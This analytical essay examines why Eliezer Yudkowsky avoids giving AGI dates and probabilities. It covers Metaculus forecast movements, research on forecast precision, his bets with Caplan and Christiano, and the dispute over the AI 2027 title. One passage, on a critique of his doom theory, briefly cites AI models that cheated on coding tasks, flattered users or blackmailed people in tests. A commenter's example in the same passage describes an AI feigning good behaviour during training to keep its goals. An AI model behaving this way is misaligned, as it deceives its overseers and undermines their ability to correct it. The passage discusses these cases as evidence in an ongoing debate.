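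A LessWrong user called artifex, commenting on Jotto999's post, was willing to assume that Yudkowsky had made the prediction, but thought most Metaculus forecasters would have made it too. To show why, artifex gave an 80% chance that the median on the general AI question would fall by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would rise by five years in the same period. Both happened, as the median went from 28 June 2036 at one time in July 2022 to 30 July 2043 in September, and was 13 March 2038 when artifex reported back. artifex didn't think this deserved much credit, since it only required knowing that the date was volatile.

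Such a prediction could come true without skill. Suppose the median follows a random walk, with yearly changes that are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 years. The standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so over three years it is 5√3, or about 8.7 years. The chance that the median ends up at least 5 years earlier is then 1 − Φ(5/(5√3)), or about 28%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

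But the prediction also succeeds if the date falls by 5 years and then recovers. Once a random path has reached that level, it is as likely to finish below it as above it. The paths that finish below are therefore half of all those that ever get there, and the chance of getting there is twice as large:

2(1 − Φ(5/(5√3))) ≈ 56%.

With a yearly standard deviation of 10 years, the chance is about 77%. The larger figure is probably more accurate, since the weakly general date rose 15 years in 14 months and then fell 14 years in six. Choosing peaks and troughs does exaggerate the volatility, though. artifex's 80% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 years.

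Even if Yudkowsky had been certain of the fall, he would have gained only 0.8 bits over someone who believed in the first random walk, and 0.4 bits over someone who believed in the second. A fall of 5 years within a single month is far less likely, at about 8% with the larger standard deviation and one in 1,900 with the smaller. Real forecasts jump when there is news, so the model underestimates how often quick falls happen. Predicting the one-month fall with high confidence would have been impressive, but he had asked about a period of three years.

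Eli Tyre objected that nobody would have held the question against Yudkowsky if the date had not moved. A forecaster who publishes a 90% chance of a five-year fall gains 0.2 bits if it happens and loses 1.2 if it does not, compared with someone who gives the 77% of the more volatile random walk. Yudkowsky asked for the gain after the fact without ever having risked the loss.

Yudkowsky may also have helped move the date. Scott Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had announced in early April that he had become extremely pessimistic about surviving AI. Yudkowsky's earlier debate with Christiano had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percent. Alexander, who admitted to being somewhat panicked too, worried about an information cascade, in which people in a small group take each other's alarm as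 evidence, but he didn't know whether this had affected the forecast.

New forecasters could also have moved the date. A commenter on Leong counted 284 people on the question a month before the drop and 354 after it. If each had given one date, with equal weight, and all 70 newcomers had chosen earlier dates than everyone else, the median would have moved to what had been the 38th percentile without any of the original forecasters changing their minds. The newcomers may well have had useful information, but their arrival doesn't show that the original forecasters were slow to learn.

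### Why Gato was news

Yudkowsky was scornful of forecasters who needed Gato to change their minds, but Gato settled David Johnston's doubt about whether anyone would combine language and game playing in a single system. Johnston explained under Jotto999's post that he no longer saw much chance of AI being capable of each part of the weakly general test long before anyone built a system that passed it. He had forecast 2034 when the community forecast 2042, and he moved to 2026 after Gato.

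This was a reasonable response to the question's wording. Johnston had learned what DeepMind was interested in building, which affected the date of the test even if he learned nothing about how soon AI would match people at most intellectual work. Yudkowsky could still say that someone was bound to try the combination and the forecasters should have given this more weight. To show that, he would have needed to give a probability and a date. His remark that Gato hadn't changed his view could reflect better foresight, or he may have had a different event in mind.

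Johnston added that he tended to defer somewhat to the community. If many forecasters do this, each adjusts a little when the others do, and the community forecast can take a while to reflect news. That would produce the kind of drift Yudkowsky complained about, though Johnston's own date was eight years ahead of the community's before Gato.

### What a long drift would show

A single fall in the forecast date can come from news, chance or a change in who is forecasting. But when a crowd is slow to learn, each move makes another in the same direction more likely. If the evidence already points to 2030 and the crowd, now at 2050, closes a fifth of the gap every year, its forecast will move to 2046 next year and about 2043 the year after. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the next date.

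Such a drift becomes easier to tell from chance over time, because it grows in proportion to time while a random walk's standard deviation grows only with its square root. If the standard deviation is 5 years after one year, a drift of 5 years per year is then one standard deviation, which is not unusual. After nine years it is three standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce.

The stricter date offers some support for Yudkowsky on this test. Its median fell about 39 years in six years, from about 2070 in 2020 to November 2030 in mid-2026. A random walk with a standard deviation of 10 years would end that far down about 6% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 5 years would do so less than once in a thousand. The evidence is much weaker if the test starts in April 2022, when he made his complaint. The median has fallen between 14 and 15 years from that point,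 and the two random walks would fall at least that far about 24% and 8% of the time. Most of that fall had happened by March 2023. Since March 2023, the stricter date has moved by only two or three years overall, with a rise along the way, and the weakly general date has become later.

Probabilities for a fixed date avoid the trouble with medians. In April 2022 the community gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2032. By mid-2026 it gave a 50% chance by November 2030, so its probability for 2032 had at least doubled. Even a forecaster who made no mistakes could see a 25% forecast reach 50% in up to half of all cases. When such a forecaster reaches 50%, the event happens half the time, so if the forecast reached 50% in more than half of all cases, the event would happen more than 25% of the time and the original forecast would have been too low. The doubling is therefore at most weak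 evidence that the Metaculus forecasters had been too slow.

Other forecasters have also moved their dates in both directions. In FutureSearch's comparison, most people's dates became earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several, including Metaculus forecasters as a group, then moved later during 2025, and everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reminded readers that they had promised to update in both directions. Kokotajlo had just moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

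In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast sharply earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. The mid-2026 Metaculus medians don't reflect whatever prompted this, so their next change may well be to an earlier date too. The FutureSearch comparison expressed a similar feeling about its own forecast in April, and took this as a sign that the forecast should probably be updated immediately.

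Forecasters who take scores seriously therefore regard predictable updating as a fault and look for it in themselves. artifex agreed that the Metaculus median moved in partly predictable ways, even after allowing for the innocent reasons, and blamed forecasters' lack of time. Almost all of them were unpaid, the site had thousands of questions, and only 601 people had earned more than 1,000 points, a total that took very little forecasting to reach. Anyone willing to spend an afternoon on one neglected question could probably improve on its median. But artifex thought that showing oneself to be a better forecaster than the others would take something like winning a tournament.

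A recent Metaculus question about when someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, fits Yudkowsky's description better than the AGI dates do. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecast was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and had fallen to 2035 just before Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof in November. The forecast had moved in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. Mowshowitz thought it slightly unfair to treat 2035 as the forecasters' current view, because many of them don't update their numbers regularly, but he doubted that they really expected a proof anywhere near 2026. This is only one question, and people noticed it because the result was so surprising. However, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated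 it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasters had underestimated the speed of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Yudkowsky remarked that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier", but again gave no earlier date of his own.

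## Why does he decline to give dates and probabilities?

Yudkowsky has explained several times why he avoids dates and probabilities, and his defenders have added other reasons. Some concern Yudkowsky himself, such as whether he can turn a feeling into a number without making it less accurate. Others concern his audience or the limits of what anyone can foresee. The reasons don't all justify the same omissions, and a good reason to keep a year out of a headline may not justify refusing to write down a wide range of dates.

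### Are invented numbers worse than intuition?

Yudkowsky first explained his reluctance in a 2008 essay, *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. He holds that the laws of probability govern all good reasoning, but he advised people against making up probabilities to express their feelings. People catch a ball better by relying on the brain's built-in mechanisms than by calculating a probability distribution over where it will land, and he thought the same was often true of other judgments. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. If someone translates a gut feeling into "one in a thousand", we shouldn't expect such events to happen once in a thousand times. For this reason, he generally wrote "maybe" and "probably" instead of 40% or 70%.

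His example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the world. A conference speaker had estimated at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the physicists' safety analysis was wrong and, if it was wrong, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world. The product is at least one in a million. Yudkowsky accepted that the physicists might be wrong, but objected that the numbers made a shaky guess look authoritative. He also objected that people could conclude from them that another physics paper might reduce the risk, when he thought the speaker would have made up the same numbers whatever physicists had published.

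He admitted that his feelings about the collider were inconsistent. A lottery device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider did. But he didn't think he could make a million statements as well supported as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once, which implies that the collider was the greater risk.

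A commenter showed that these preferences are circular. Suppose a hat contains a million such statements, and the world ends if someone draws a false one. Yudkowsky expects more than one to be false, so he should prefer the lottery to the hat. But drawing from the hat stakes the world on a single statement, and he would rather stake it on any one of them than on the lottery. Yudkowsky had said in the essay that he didn't know how to resolve the inconsistency, and that accuracy matters more than consistency. This is reasonable, since changing one of the two feelings arbitrarily wouldn't make him more accurate. Still, he found the contradiction by trying out numbers, and he listed this among the benefits of using them.

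Robin Hanson disagreed in the comments, arguing that most reasoning about social matters doesn't start from concrete numbers, so Yudkowsky's rule would forbid numbers in most of it. He advised picking a number out of the air and revising it on the slightest evidence that it doesn't fit the others. He thought the biggest problem was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number.

Yudkowsky applied his rule to AGI in the December 2021 essay on Cotra's report. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and said he had not turned his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the probabilities would be "stupider". Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky would get better at it with practice, and asked how he could know whether his intuitions were any good without testing them.

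Yudkowsky's intuition about when AGI will arrive may well be better than any number he would attach to it, but that doesn't make the intuition good. Its quality is hard to judge because nobody has seen AGI arrive even once, whereas a good fielder has misjudged thousands of balls and seen each of them land within seconds.

### What forecasters lose by being vague

Vague words have drawbacks too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this episode before measuring how much accuracy forecasters lose when their numbers are made less precise.

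They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With two categories, which correspond roughly to "we judge that it will" and "we judge that it won't", every forecast became 25% or 75%. Three categories stood for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for a set of phrases such as "very likely". The table shows how much rounding worsened the average Brier score.

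| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 12% | 2% |
| Untrained individuals | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Trained groups | 49% | 18% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40% |

A few questions inflate the superforecasters' averages, but their median losses were still 142%, 55% and 10%. They lost the most because they had often been confident and right. A forecaster who says 97% and is right gets a Brier score of 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 75% raises the score to 0.0625, about 70 times worse.

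There is also evidence that forecasters can learn this precision. The tournament's organisers gave randomly selected forecasters an hour's training in subjects such as base rates and cognitive biases. The training improved their Brier scores, and trained forecasters could also make finer distinctions between probabilities. Education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers accounted for overall accuracy. Jotto999's claim about practice therefore has good support, at least for questions that resolve soon enough to provide feedback.

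The study is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's own case. On average, forecasters made their predictions 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. All the forecasters also started with numbers, which the researchers rounded afterwards, so the study didn't test Yudkowsky's fear that putting a wordless feeling into numbers makes the judgment worse.

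One result does give him some support. When the researchers rounded forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% to the middle of their category, the median logarithmic score for all forecasters improved by 7.5%, although superforecasters' scores got worse. Most people seem to be overconfident when they state extreme probabilities, so someone who feels almost certain about the fate of the world has reason to distrust the figure that comes to mind.

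Jotto999 thought that an uncertain forecaster should give a wider distribution. Another LessWrong user, adamShimi, replied that Yudkowsky might have beliefs that support qualitative predictions but no particular distribution. Picking one would be like taking one of an equation's many solutions and calling it "the" solution. A wider distribution has the same problem, because it is still only one of those that fit his beliefs. Yudkowsky could still give a range of probabilities, however. Even the crude categories in the study preserved much of what ordinary forecasters knew.

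### Do dates harm people's mental health?

In the 2021 essay, Yudkowsky also wrote that, in his experience, AGI timelines "are not great for one's mental health", and that he worried other people had weaker "immune systems" than his own.

Jotto999 didn't believe this explained Yudkowsky's silence, given how he talked about AI in public. Jotto999 called the pessimistic announcement of April 2022 "blatant fearmongering", and argued that if Yudkowsky thought he had detected a danger to the whole world, he should give a transparent and level-headed assessment of it. MondSemmel objected that fearmongering means intentionally frightening people when it isn't necessary or reasonable. Jotto999 accepted the definition but still found the fear unreasonable, and thought a probability of extinction near 99% overstated the odds by a factor of about 1,000.

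Yudkowsky could warn of extinction and avoid dates without contradicting himself, because some people can live with a danger that has no date but would start counting the days if someone named a year. A probability distribution might also reassure someone who lies awake expecting the end next spring. Yudkowsky offers only his own experience as evidence, and nobody in the discussion had anything better. But his December 2022 tweet suggesting that children might not live to see kindergarten is hard to reconcile with this concern, since it implied a date in an especially upsetting way.

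He could also record a forecast without revealing it by publishing only its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. Nobody could practically work out the forecast from the hash, but once he released the text, anyone could check that it produced the same hash. He would have to limit himself to one hash, since someone who publishes fifty can later reveal only the best forecast. This would protect vulnerable readers until he chose to release the text.

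### Timelines as astrological signs

By December 2025, Yudkowsky was complaining more about how other people used numbers than about how numbers affected his own thinking. In the LessWrong thread about Open Philanthropy, he said he had long been yelling at people to stop "trading their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs". He thought they had since moved on to made-up numbers for p(doom), the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

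The comparison fits a lot of casual talk about AI. A person who introduces herself at a party with "ten years, 30%" tells people which camp she belongs to without saying what will happen in ten years or what the 30% refers to, and nobody is likely to check whether she was right. A forecast with resolution criteria on a public site doesn't have these faults, so Yudkowsky's complaint is a better argument against casual numbers than against scorable ones.

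He also criticised the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025 about AI progress leading to superintelligence. He called the title "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He had kept quiet when the scenario came out because he expected objecting to have no effect.

Kokotajlo was surprised. His group had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, and he was fairly confident they would have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained. Yudkowsky noted that his own silence may have been an error. Kokotajlo had argued for a while for the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but when he checked the group's survey, he found that he had ranked it third, behind "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". In hindsight, he thought only that one would have been better than the title they used.

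Oliver Habryka defended the date. He thought people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly and publicly, so that others treat the problem as urgent and so that they "can stand corrected when it doesn't happen". Another participant thought no other title would have attracted as much attention. A member of Kokotajlo's group said *AI 2027* had never been a confident prediction of AGI in 2027. The group had considered that year plausible and roughly the most likely, and had said so on the website.

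Yudkowsky was right that the title would lose the group some credibility. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025), a year-end list from a publication about AI, included *AI 2027* and made fun of Kokotajlo for saying that his group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published it. But Transformer also said that seemingly everyone, including US Vice President JD Vance, had read the scenario or at least seen a tweet about it. The group's forecasts have since moved back towards 2027, which may weaken the joke.

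The mockery was possible because the year in the title differed from the group's own median, which is a good argument against putting a single year on the cover. Publishing the whole distribution avoids this problem and lets readers see that the title is only a headline.

In the same thread, a participant told Yudkowsky that he could have rejected Cotra's method without calling her timelines too long, by saying only that if AGI came late, it wouldn't be for her reasons. Yudkowsky conceded that when he calls someone's estimate invalid, there is "a certain justice" in their asking which way it is wrong. If so, it seems just as fair to ask roughly how far off it is.

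### Can someone foresee the end but not the date?

His most substantial reason is that some outcomes are predictable even when the path to them is not, as he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think nobody can predict what a mature AI will want, but that it almost certainly won't want what people want. Similarly, nobody can predict the winning lottery ticket, but anyone holding one ticket out of ten million can be almost sure it will lose. They think humans would survive only if an AI acquired goals from a very small part of the possible range.

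Someone can also know that an event will happen without knowing when. Suppose a gambler with $100 keeps betting $1 on red at an American roulette wheel, where red wins on 18 of the 38 numbers. If she never stops, she is certain to go broke. This takes 1,900 spins on average, but the standard deviation is about 830 spins, so nobody can predict exactly when it will happen. Elizabeth van Nostrand, whose remarks Rob Bensinger quoted under Jotto999's post, gave an example from finance. An investor can be right that a share is overpriced but unable to profit because they don't know when the price will fall.

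It is therefore reasonable to be more certain of the outcome than of its date. But someone who understands roulette can also give probabilities for when the gambler will go broke and predict what happens before then. After 500 spins, for example, she has about an 87% chance of having lost money. If she kept winning for thousands of spins, we would start to doubt that the wheel was as described.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares offer nothing comparable to the 500 spins. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They say a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should predict something about today's systems, which developers train by the same methods. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".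 They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists.

Barnett and colleagues quote the book's warning that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. They compare the AI to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They also say Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models, or how easily developers would get them to act friendly, and then insisted their theory had always been compatible with both.

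The book's online appendix lists evidence from existing systems, including models that cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or blackmailed people in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also cheat, flatter and blackmail, so the cases fit human drives better. That argument is hard to reconcile with their title. If observations of today's models can favour a rival theory, then Yudkowsky's theory has testable implications for those models, and the objection should be that it fits the evidence poorly.

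It may be fairer to say that little that happens before the end could count strongly against the theory. If some kind of misbehaviour has a 50% chance under the theory and a 40% chance under a rival, seeing it provides only about a third of a bit of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't published such probabilities, so readers have to guess even which theory makes the misbehaviour more likely. Yudkowsky's reason for not betting with Christiano also suggests that early events would be a weak test, since he expected the two of them to agree about the next few years.

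A commenter under the essay gave what seems to be the best reply, which is that the dangerous behaviour may require abilities that today's AIs lack. For example, an AI might behave well during training only to keep its developers from changing its goals, but it would have to be able to plan this. If someone can describe such a strategy and a more capable system could carry it out, that is a reason for concern even if no current system does it. The commenter added that when researchers do produce the behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. If so, asking for empirical evidence and then rejecting it is unfair.

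The commenter is right that an argument can justify concern before there is direct evidence. Engineers can work out that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried, but they have tested their steel under smaller loads. Barnett and colleagues are asking for that kind of testing.

Whether such tests are possible depends partly on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a sharp division between an AI that is too weak to kill everyone and one that would succeed if it tried, and they argue that methods tested before that point must work on the first try after it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period between the two. They compare AIs in that period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. If they are right, Yudkowsky's theory should yield risky predictions about those AIs, and he could state them now. If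 he is right about the sharp division, there may be few tests to propose, and his theory could be true without earning him much credit as a forecaster beforehand.

A prediction without a date is also hard to prove wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), an article on scored prediction contests, describes a common defence among forecasters when an event they predicted hasn't happened: they say it "will happen eventually". Sometimes they are right, but without probabilities for particular dates, no number of uneventful years can count against the forecast. A very wide probability distribution over dates would solve this, and Yudkowsky could still say that he is much more certain of the end than of its date.

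### Reasons that other people give for him

Commenters under Jotto999's post gave some of the most practical reasons. One of them, lc, called public AGI dates "a lose-lose situation" for someone who works on AI safety. lc argued that everyone will be dead if the forecast is right, and that if it is wrong, people who never make predictions will use it to portray the forecaster as a kook. In lc's scenario, everyone then stops listening, and AGI arrives five years later.

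MondSemmel raised a related problem with scoring forecasts of extinction. Someone who gives extinction by 2030 a 60% chance will get a Brier score of 0.36 if humanity survives. If it doesn't, the score would be a better 0.16, but nobody would be alive to calculate it.

But this applies only to forecasts of extinction. Yudkowsky could forecast what AI will be able to do, how quickly it will improve or how governments will respond, and people would still be around to see that he was right. His bet with Christiano on the mathematical olympiad was one such forecast.

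Two other users replied to lc. One, swarriner, argued that Yudkowsky's name was already synonymous with AI doom, so being vague about dates did little to protect his reputation. Swarriner added that Yudkowsky had built that reputation on open reasoning and should want people to be able to find his mistakes. The other, Adam B, thought a concrete forecast might persuade more people to work on the problem. If they succeeded, the forecast would turn out less accurate, but that seemed acceptable in exchange for survival.

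Even lc gave a less charitable explanation in another comment, writing that the reputational risk of regular Metaculus forecasts would matter more to Yudkowsky than losing a thousand dollars, and that his absence from the site "says a lot to me". Jotto999 also suspected that Yudkowsky didn't want to lose prestige, and imagined a Nobel laureate who starts making predictions and no longer seems so special.

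Yudkowsky has an incentive to avoid being scored, because an average score would hurt his reputation for foresight much more than it would hurt an unknown hobbyist. However, he was already arguing against invented probabilities in 2008, seven years before Metaculus existed, so he didn't think of the argument to avoid the site. The incentive might still have made him slower to question the argument, as it would most people.

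MondSemmel thought that forecasting on Metaculus was a lot of work for little reward. Its points are worth nothing, and forecasters have to keep updating their predictions and may have to read pages of resolution criteria to understand a question. MondSemmel suggested that people who want Yudkowsky's forecasts could offer him money. Another user, Pablo, replied that Yudkowsky would get something more useful than points, since the site would show him how well calibrated he was and how his accuracy compared with the community's. The workload is a good reason not to become a regular forecaster, but it doesn't explain why he hasn't posted even one distribution for AGI.

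Another defence is that the date makes no difference to what people should do. A reader of the 2021 essay compared the situation to being forced to play Russian roulette every Thanksgiving, with the number of bullets depending on the state of technology. The player could try to calculate the year of his death, but would do better to look for a way out of the game. The reader admitted that the calculation had some use, since the escape plan might depend on how much time was left.

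That exception is important because a funder with thirty years might pay for students to train as researchers, while one with only three might do better to spend everything on a political campaign. Yudkowsky seems to agree that dates matter here, since part of his complaint about Open Philanthropy was that it had based its funding on timelines that were too long.

### Does he hold other people to a stricter standard?

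Yudkowsky has asked other people for predictions and criticised them when they had none ready. The best example is in his October 2017 essay *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that AGI would have no equivalent of a fire alarm, which makes it socially acceptable for everyone to start worrying at once. He said that people hesitate without one because they are afraid of looking foolish, and cited an experiment in which a student alone in a room responded to a fire 75% of the time. In an excerpt in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he argued that people could either act without such a signal or wait until it was too late to help much.

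In the essay, he recalled a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident AI could not achieve in the next two years. Nobody answered at first. Then one panelist tentatively suggested a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and another suggested a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program has to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored between 50% and 60%, and within months a new result reached about 70%.

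Yudkowsky gave the second researcher credit for leaving a wide margin. But he concluded from the silence that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't come from any model of progress in AI. He argued that someone who knows what will be impossible in ten years ought to know some easier things that will be impossible in two, and should have them "queued up and ready to go".

A LessWrong user agreed with Yudkowsky's main point about fire alarms but called his treatment of the panel unfair. The user argued that the researchers had to find the least impressive item in an enormous set, guess what "very confident" meant and answer in front of an audience. Demis Hassabis was in the room, and Yudkowsky had joked that he would have DeepMind do anything they named that wasn't impossible enough. They risked being laughed at for a bad answer, and few people would remember a good one. The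 user suggested that the researchers were silent because they were thinking, which Yudkowsky should have welcomed. Another commenter added that climate scientists can predict long-term trends without being able to predict the weather.

Yudkowsky's defenders have since made nearly the same excuses for him. They say that a public prediction has little upside and could make him look like a kook, that the question is very hard, and that a theory can be right about the eventual outcome without predicting much about the next few years. If these reasons excuse Yudkowsky, they also excuse the panel.

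The two cases differ because the researchers on the panel had said that AGI was far away, and Yudkowsky was testing that claim. He says he doesn't know when it will arrive, so nobody can fairly demand a precise date from him. But he is very confident that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and he has said that he sees developments in AI coming before other people do. By the standard he applied to the panel, he should have some easier predictions ready about what AIs will do before they become superhuman.

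Asking Yudkowsky his own question would be a good way to get forecasts from him. He would only have to name something specific that he is very confident won't happen within two years, without giving a date for AGI or a probability distribution. For example, someone could ask him to name the least impressive success in making AIs safe that he is very confident researchers will not achieve by the end of 2028.

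## Which bets and forecasts has he made, and what do they show?

Yudkowsky has put a few forecasts on record, despite his reasons for avoiding numbers. He has bet on AI and on UFOs, he uses a prediction market, and he once published a probability that could be scored against one of Christiano's. Readers have also inferred dates from his other remarks, some more carefully than others.

### The bet on the end of the world

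In 2017, Yudkowsky and Caplan bet on whether AI would kill everyone before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the end of the world. If AI hasn't killed everyone by the deadline, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200. The odds are even, since $100 of that is Caplan's own money returned.

Cotra misread this unusual format as odds of two to one, and took Yudkowsky to be giving at least a two-thirds chance of doom by 2030. He replied that this inference was wrong even for someone who took the odds at face value. Several people whose judgment he usually trusted had apparently seen the mistake and not corrected it. He thought the mistake was typical, because people who misread him tend to make his views sound more extreme. Cotra agreed that she had got the odds wrong.

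The bet doesn't show that he gave doom a 50% chance either. It works like a loan that he has to repay only if humanity survives, and doubling $100 over 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year. If p is his probability of extinction by 2030 and r is the interest rate he could get elsewhere, he gains on average when

200(1 − p) / (1 + r)¹³ < 100.

With no interest, the bet makes sense for Yudkowsky only if p, his probability of extinction, is above 50%. At 3% interest, p only has to be above 27%, and if he would otherwise have borrowed at 6%, the deal was good for him even if he thought extinction impossible. Caplan's side of the bet tells us just as little about his beliefs, since someone sure of survival could treat it as an investment paying 5.5%. The stakes were also small enough that either man might have bet mainly to make a point.

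### Smaller bets and Manifold

Yudkowsky lost two bets listed in LessWrong's registry, where forum users record their wagers. Two losses are weak evidence about his skill. If both bets were at even odds, someone who picks the right side 60% of the time would lose both 16% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who guesses. The losses therefore favour guessing by a factor of about 1.6, or 0.6 bits.

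In 2023 he also took the sceptical side of a bet on UFOs. A bet like this can be profitable even if it is weak evidence of foresight, because most people agree with the sceptic. If he gave the sceptical side a 99.5% chance and an ordinary sceptic gave it 99%, and that side won, his log score would be less than a hundredth of a bit better than the ordinary sceptic's.

He also has an account on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The LessWrong user teradimich had often seen people claim that Yudkowsky's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, but thought that neither his Manifold page nor his other public forecasts supported this, though teradimich gave no figures.

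Calibration is hard to judge from trades. Suppose a trader buys "yes" shares whenever the market price is 40% and he believes the probability is 60%. If he is right, 60% of those purchases will pay off. His beliefs are perfectly calibrated, but the prices he paid differ greatly from the results, and he profits from the difference. If only 20% of his purchases at 40% paid off, the prices would also differ from the results, but he would lose money. Anyone judging Yudkowsky's page would therefore need to know in which direction it departs from perfect calibration.

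### The search for a disagreement in 2021

On 14 September 2021, after Yudkowsky had spent hours criticising Christiano's essay on the pace of AI progress, the two tried to find a bet about the next few years. Yudkowsky had just written that people who believed such essays got caught out by events. Christiano asked how he could say this without making some kind of prediction himself.

Yudkowsky and Christiano started with Codex, OpenAI's code-writing program. Christiano thought it was not yet useful. He guessed that its income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He suggested that Christiano bet on his own forecast while he bet on "literally anything else". Christiano wanted a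 single threshold instead, because he didn't expect to be more surprised than Yudkowsky if Codex earned nothing. Yudkowsky then worried that competition might keep income low even if the programs were very valuable. He called any bet about the future "a hard sell", and the two did not agree on one about Codex.

Yudkowsky missed a chance here to turn his uncertainty into a scorable forecast. Suppose Christiano had given a 60% chance that income would stay near his path, and Yudkowsky, who thought almost anything could happen, had given 20%. If income had then left the path, Yudkowsky would have outscored Christiano by one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability (80% against 40%). Income that started at $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year would have reached $160 million in 2025, and by then AI coding tools were earning billions. Yudkowsky would probably have won,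 if they had agreed on which products counted.

A bet on economic growth was hard to arrange for a different reason. In his essay, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in one year before any such disaster. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve, partly because regulations would stop people from using AI in areas such as housing and medicine, but he said it was possible under his model. Christiano could win such a bet at any time, but Yudkowsky couldn't win until the end of the world, so Christiano said they would need some procedure for giving Yudkowsky credit. They never worked one out.

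Yudkowsky came closest to ruling out an outcome when he and Christiano discussed investment. Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and expected this to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The next day he wrote that spending could reach that level after all, but that the fatal system would then turn out to be an odd prototype, with most of the money having gone to other systems. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so spending has moved towards Christiano's forecast, but Yudkowsky's second remark makes it unclear how much this should count against him.

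Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would do worse than other companies that stood to gain from AI, and offered to compare it with the manufacturer TSMC. Yudkowsky said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, but made no prediction of his own. By 2025 Nvidia's shares had risen far more than TSMC's, so Christiano was wrong, but Yudkowsky gained nothing because he had not taken the other side.

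Each man complained that the other's view predicted too little. Yudkowsky said he didn't know what concrete predictions followed from Christiano's view, or which of them differed from his own. Christiano said that Yudkowsky's model predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". On the evidence of that evening, Christiano had the better case, because he offered amounts of money, growth rates and a pair of shares, while Yudkowsky mostly described what wouldn't surprise him.

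Yudkowsky later objected to the impression that he had contributed nothing. In the comments under Christiano's write-up of the bet they finally made, he listed several things that he had said were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own:

- programmers of fairly ordinary ability earning $10 million a year
- the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends
- someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model

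Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model before people had faced the danger from AI. Yudkowsky did try to find a disagreement, but two of his three examples were things that neither man expected.

He also guessed in a comment that a model the size of GPT-3 ought to be able to translate well. Christiano said this wouldn't surprise him, so when language models became very good translators, the result didn't favor either man's view over the other's.

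### The Olympiad forecast and its terms

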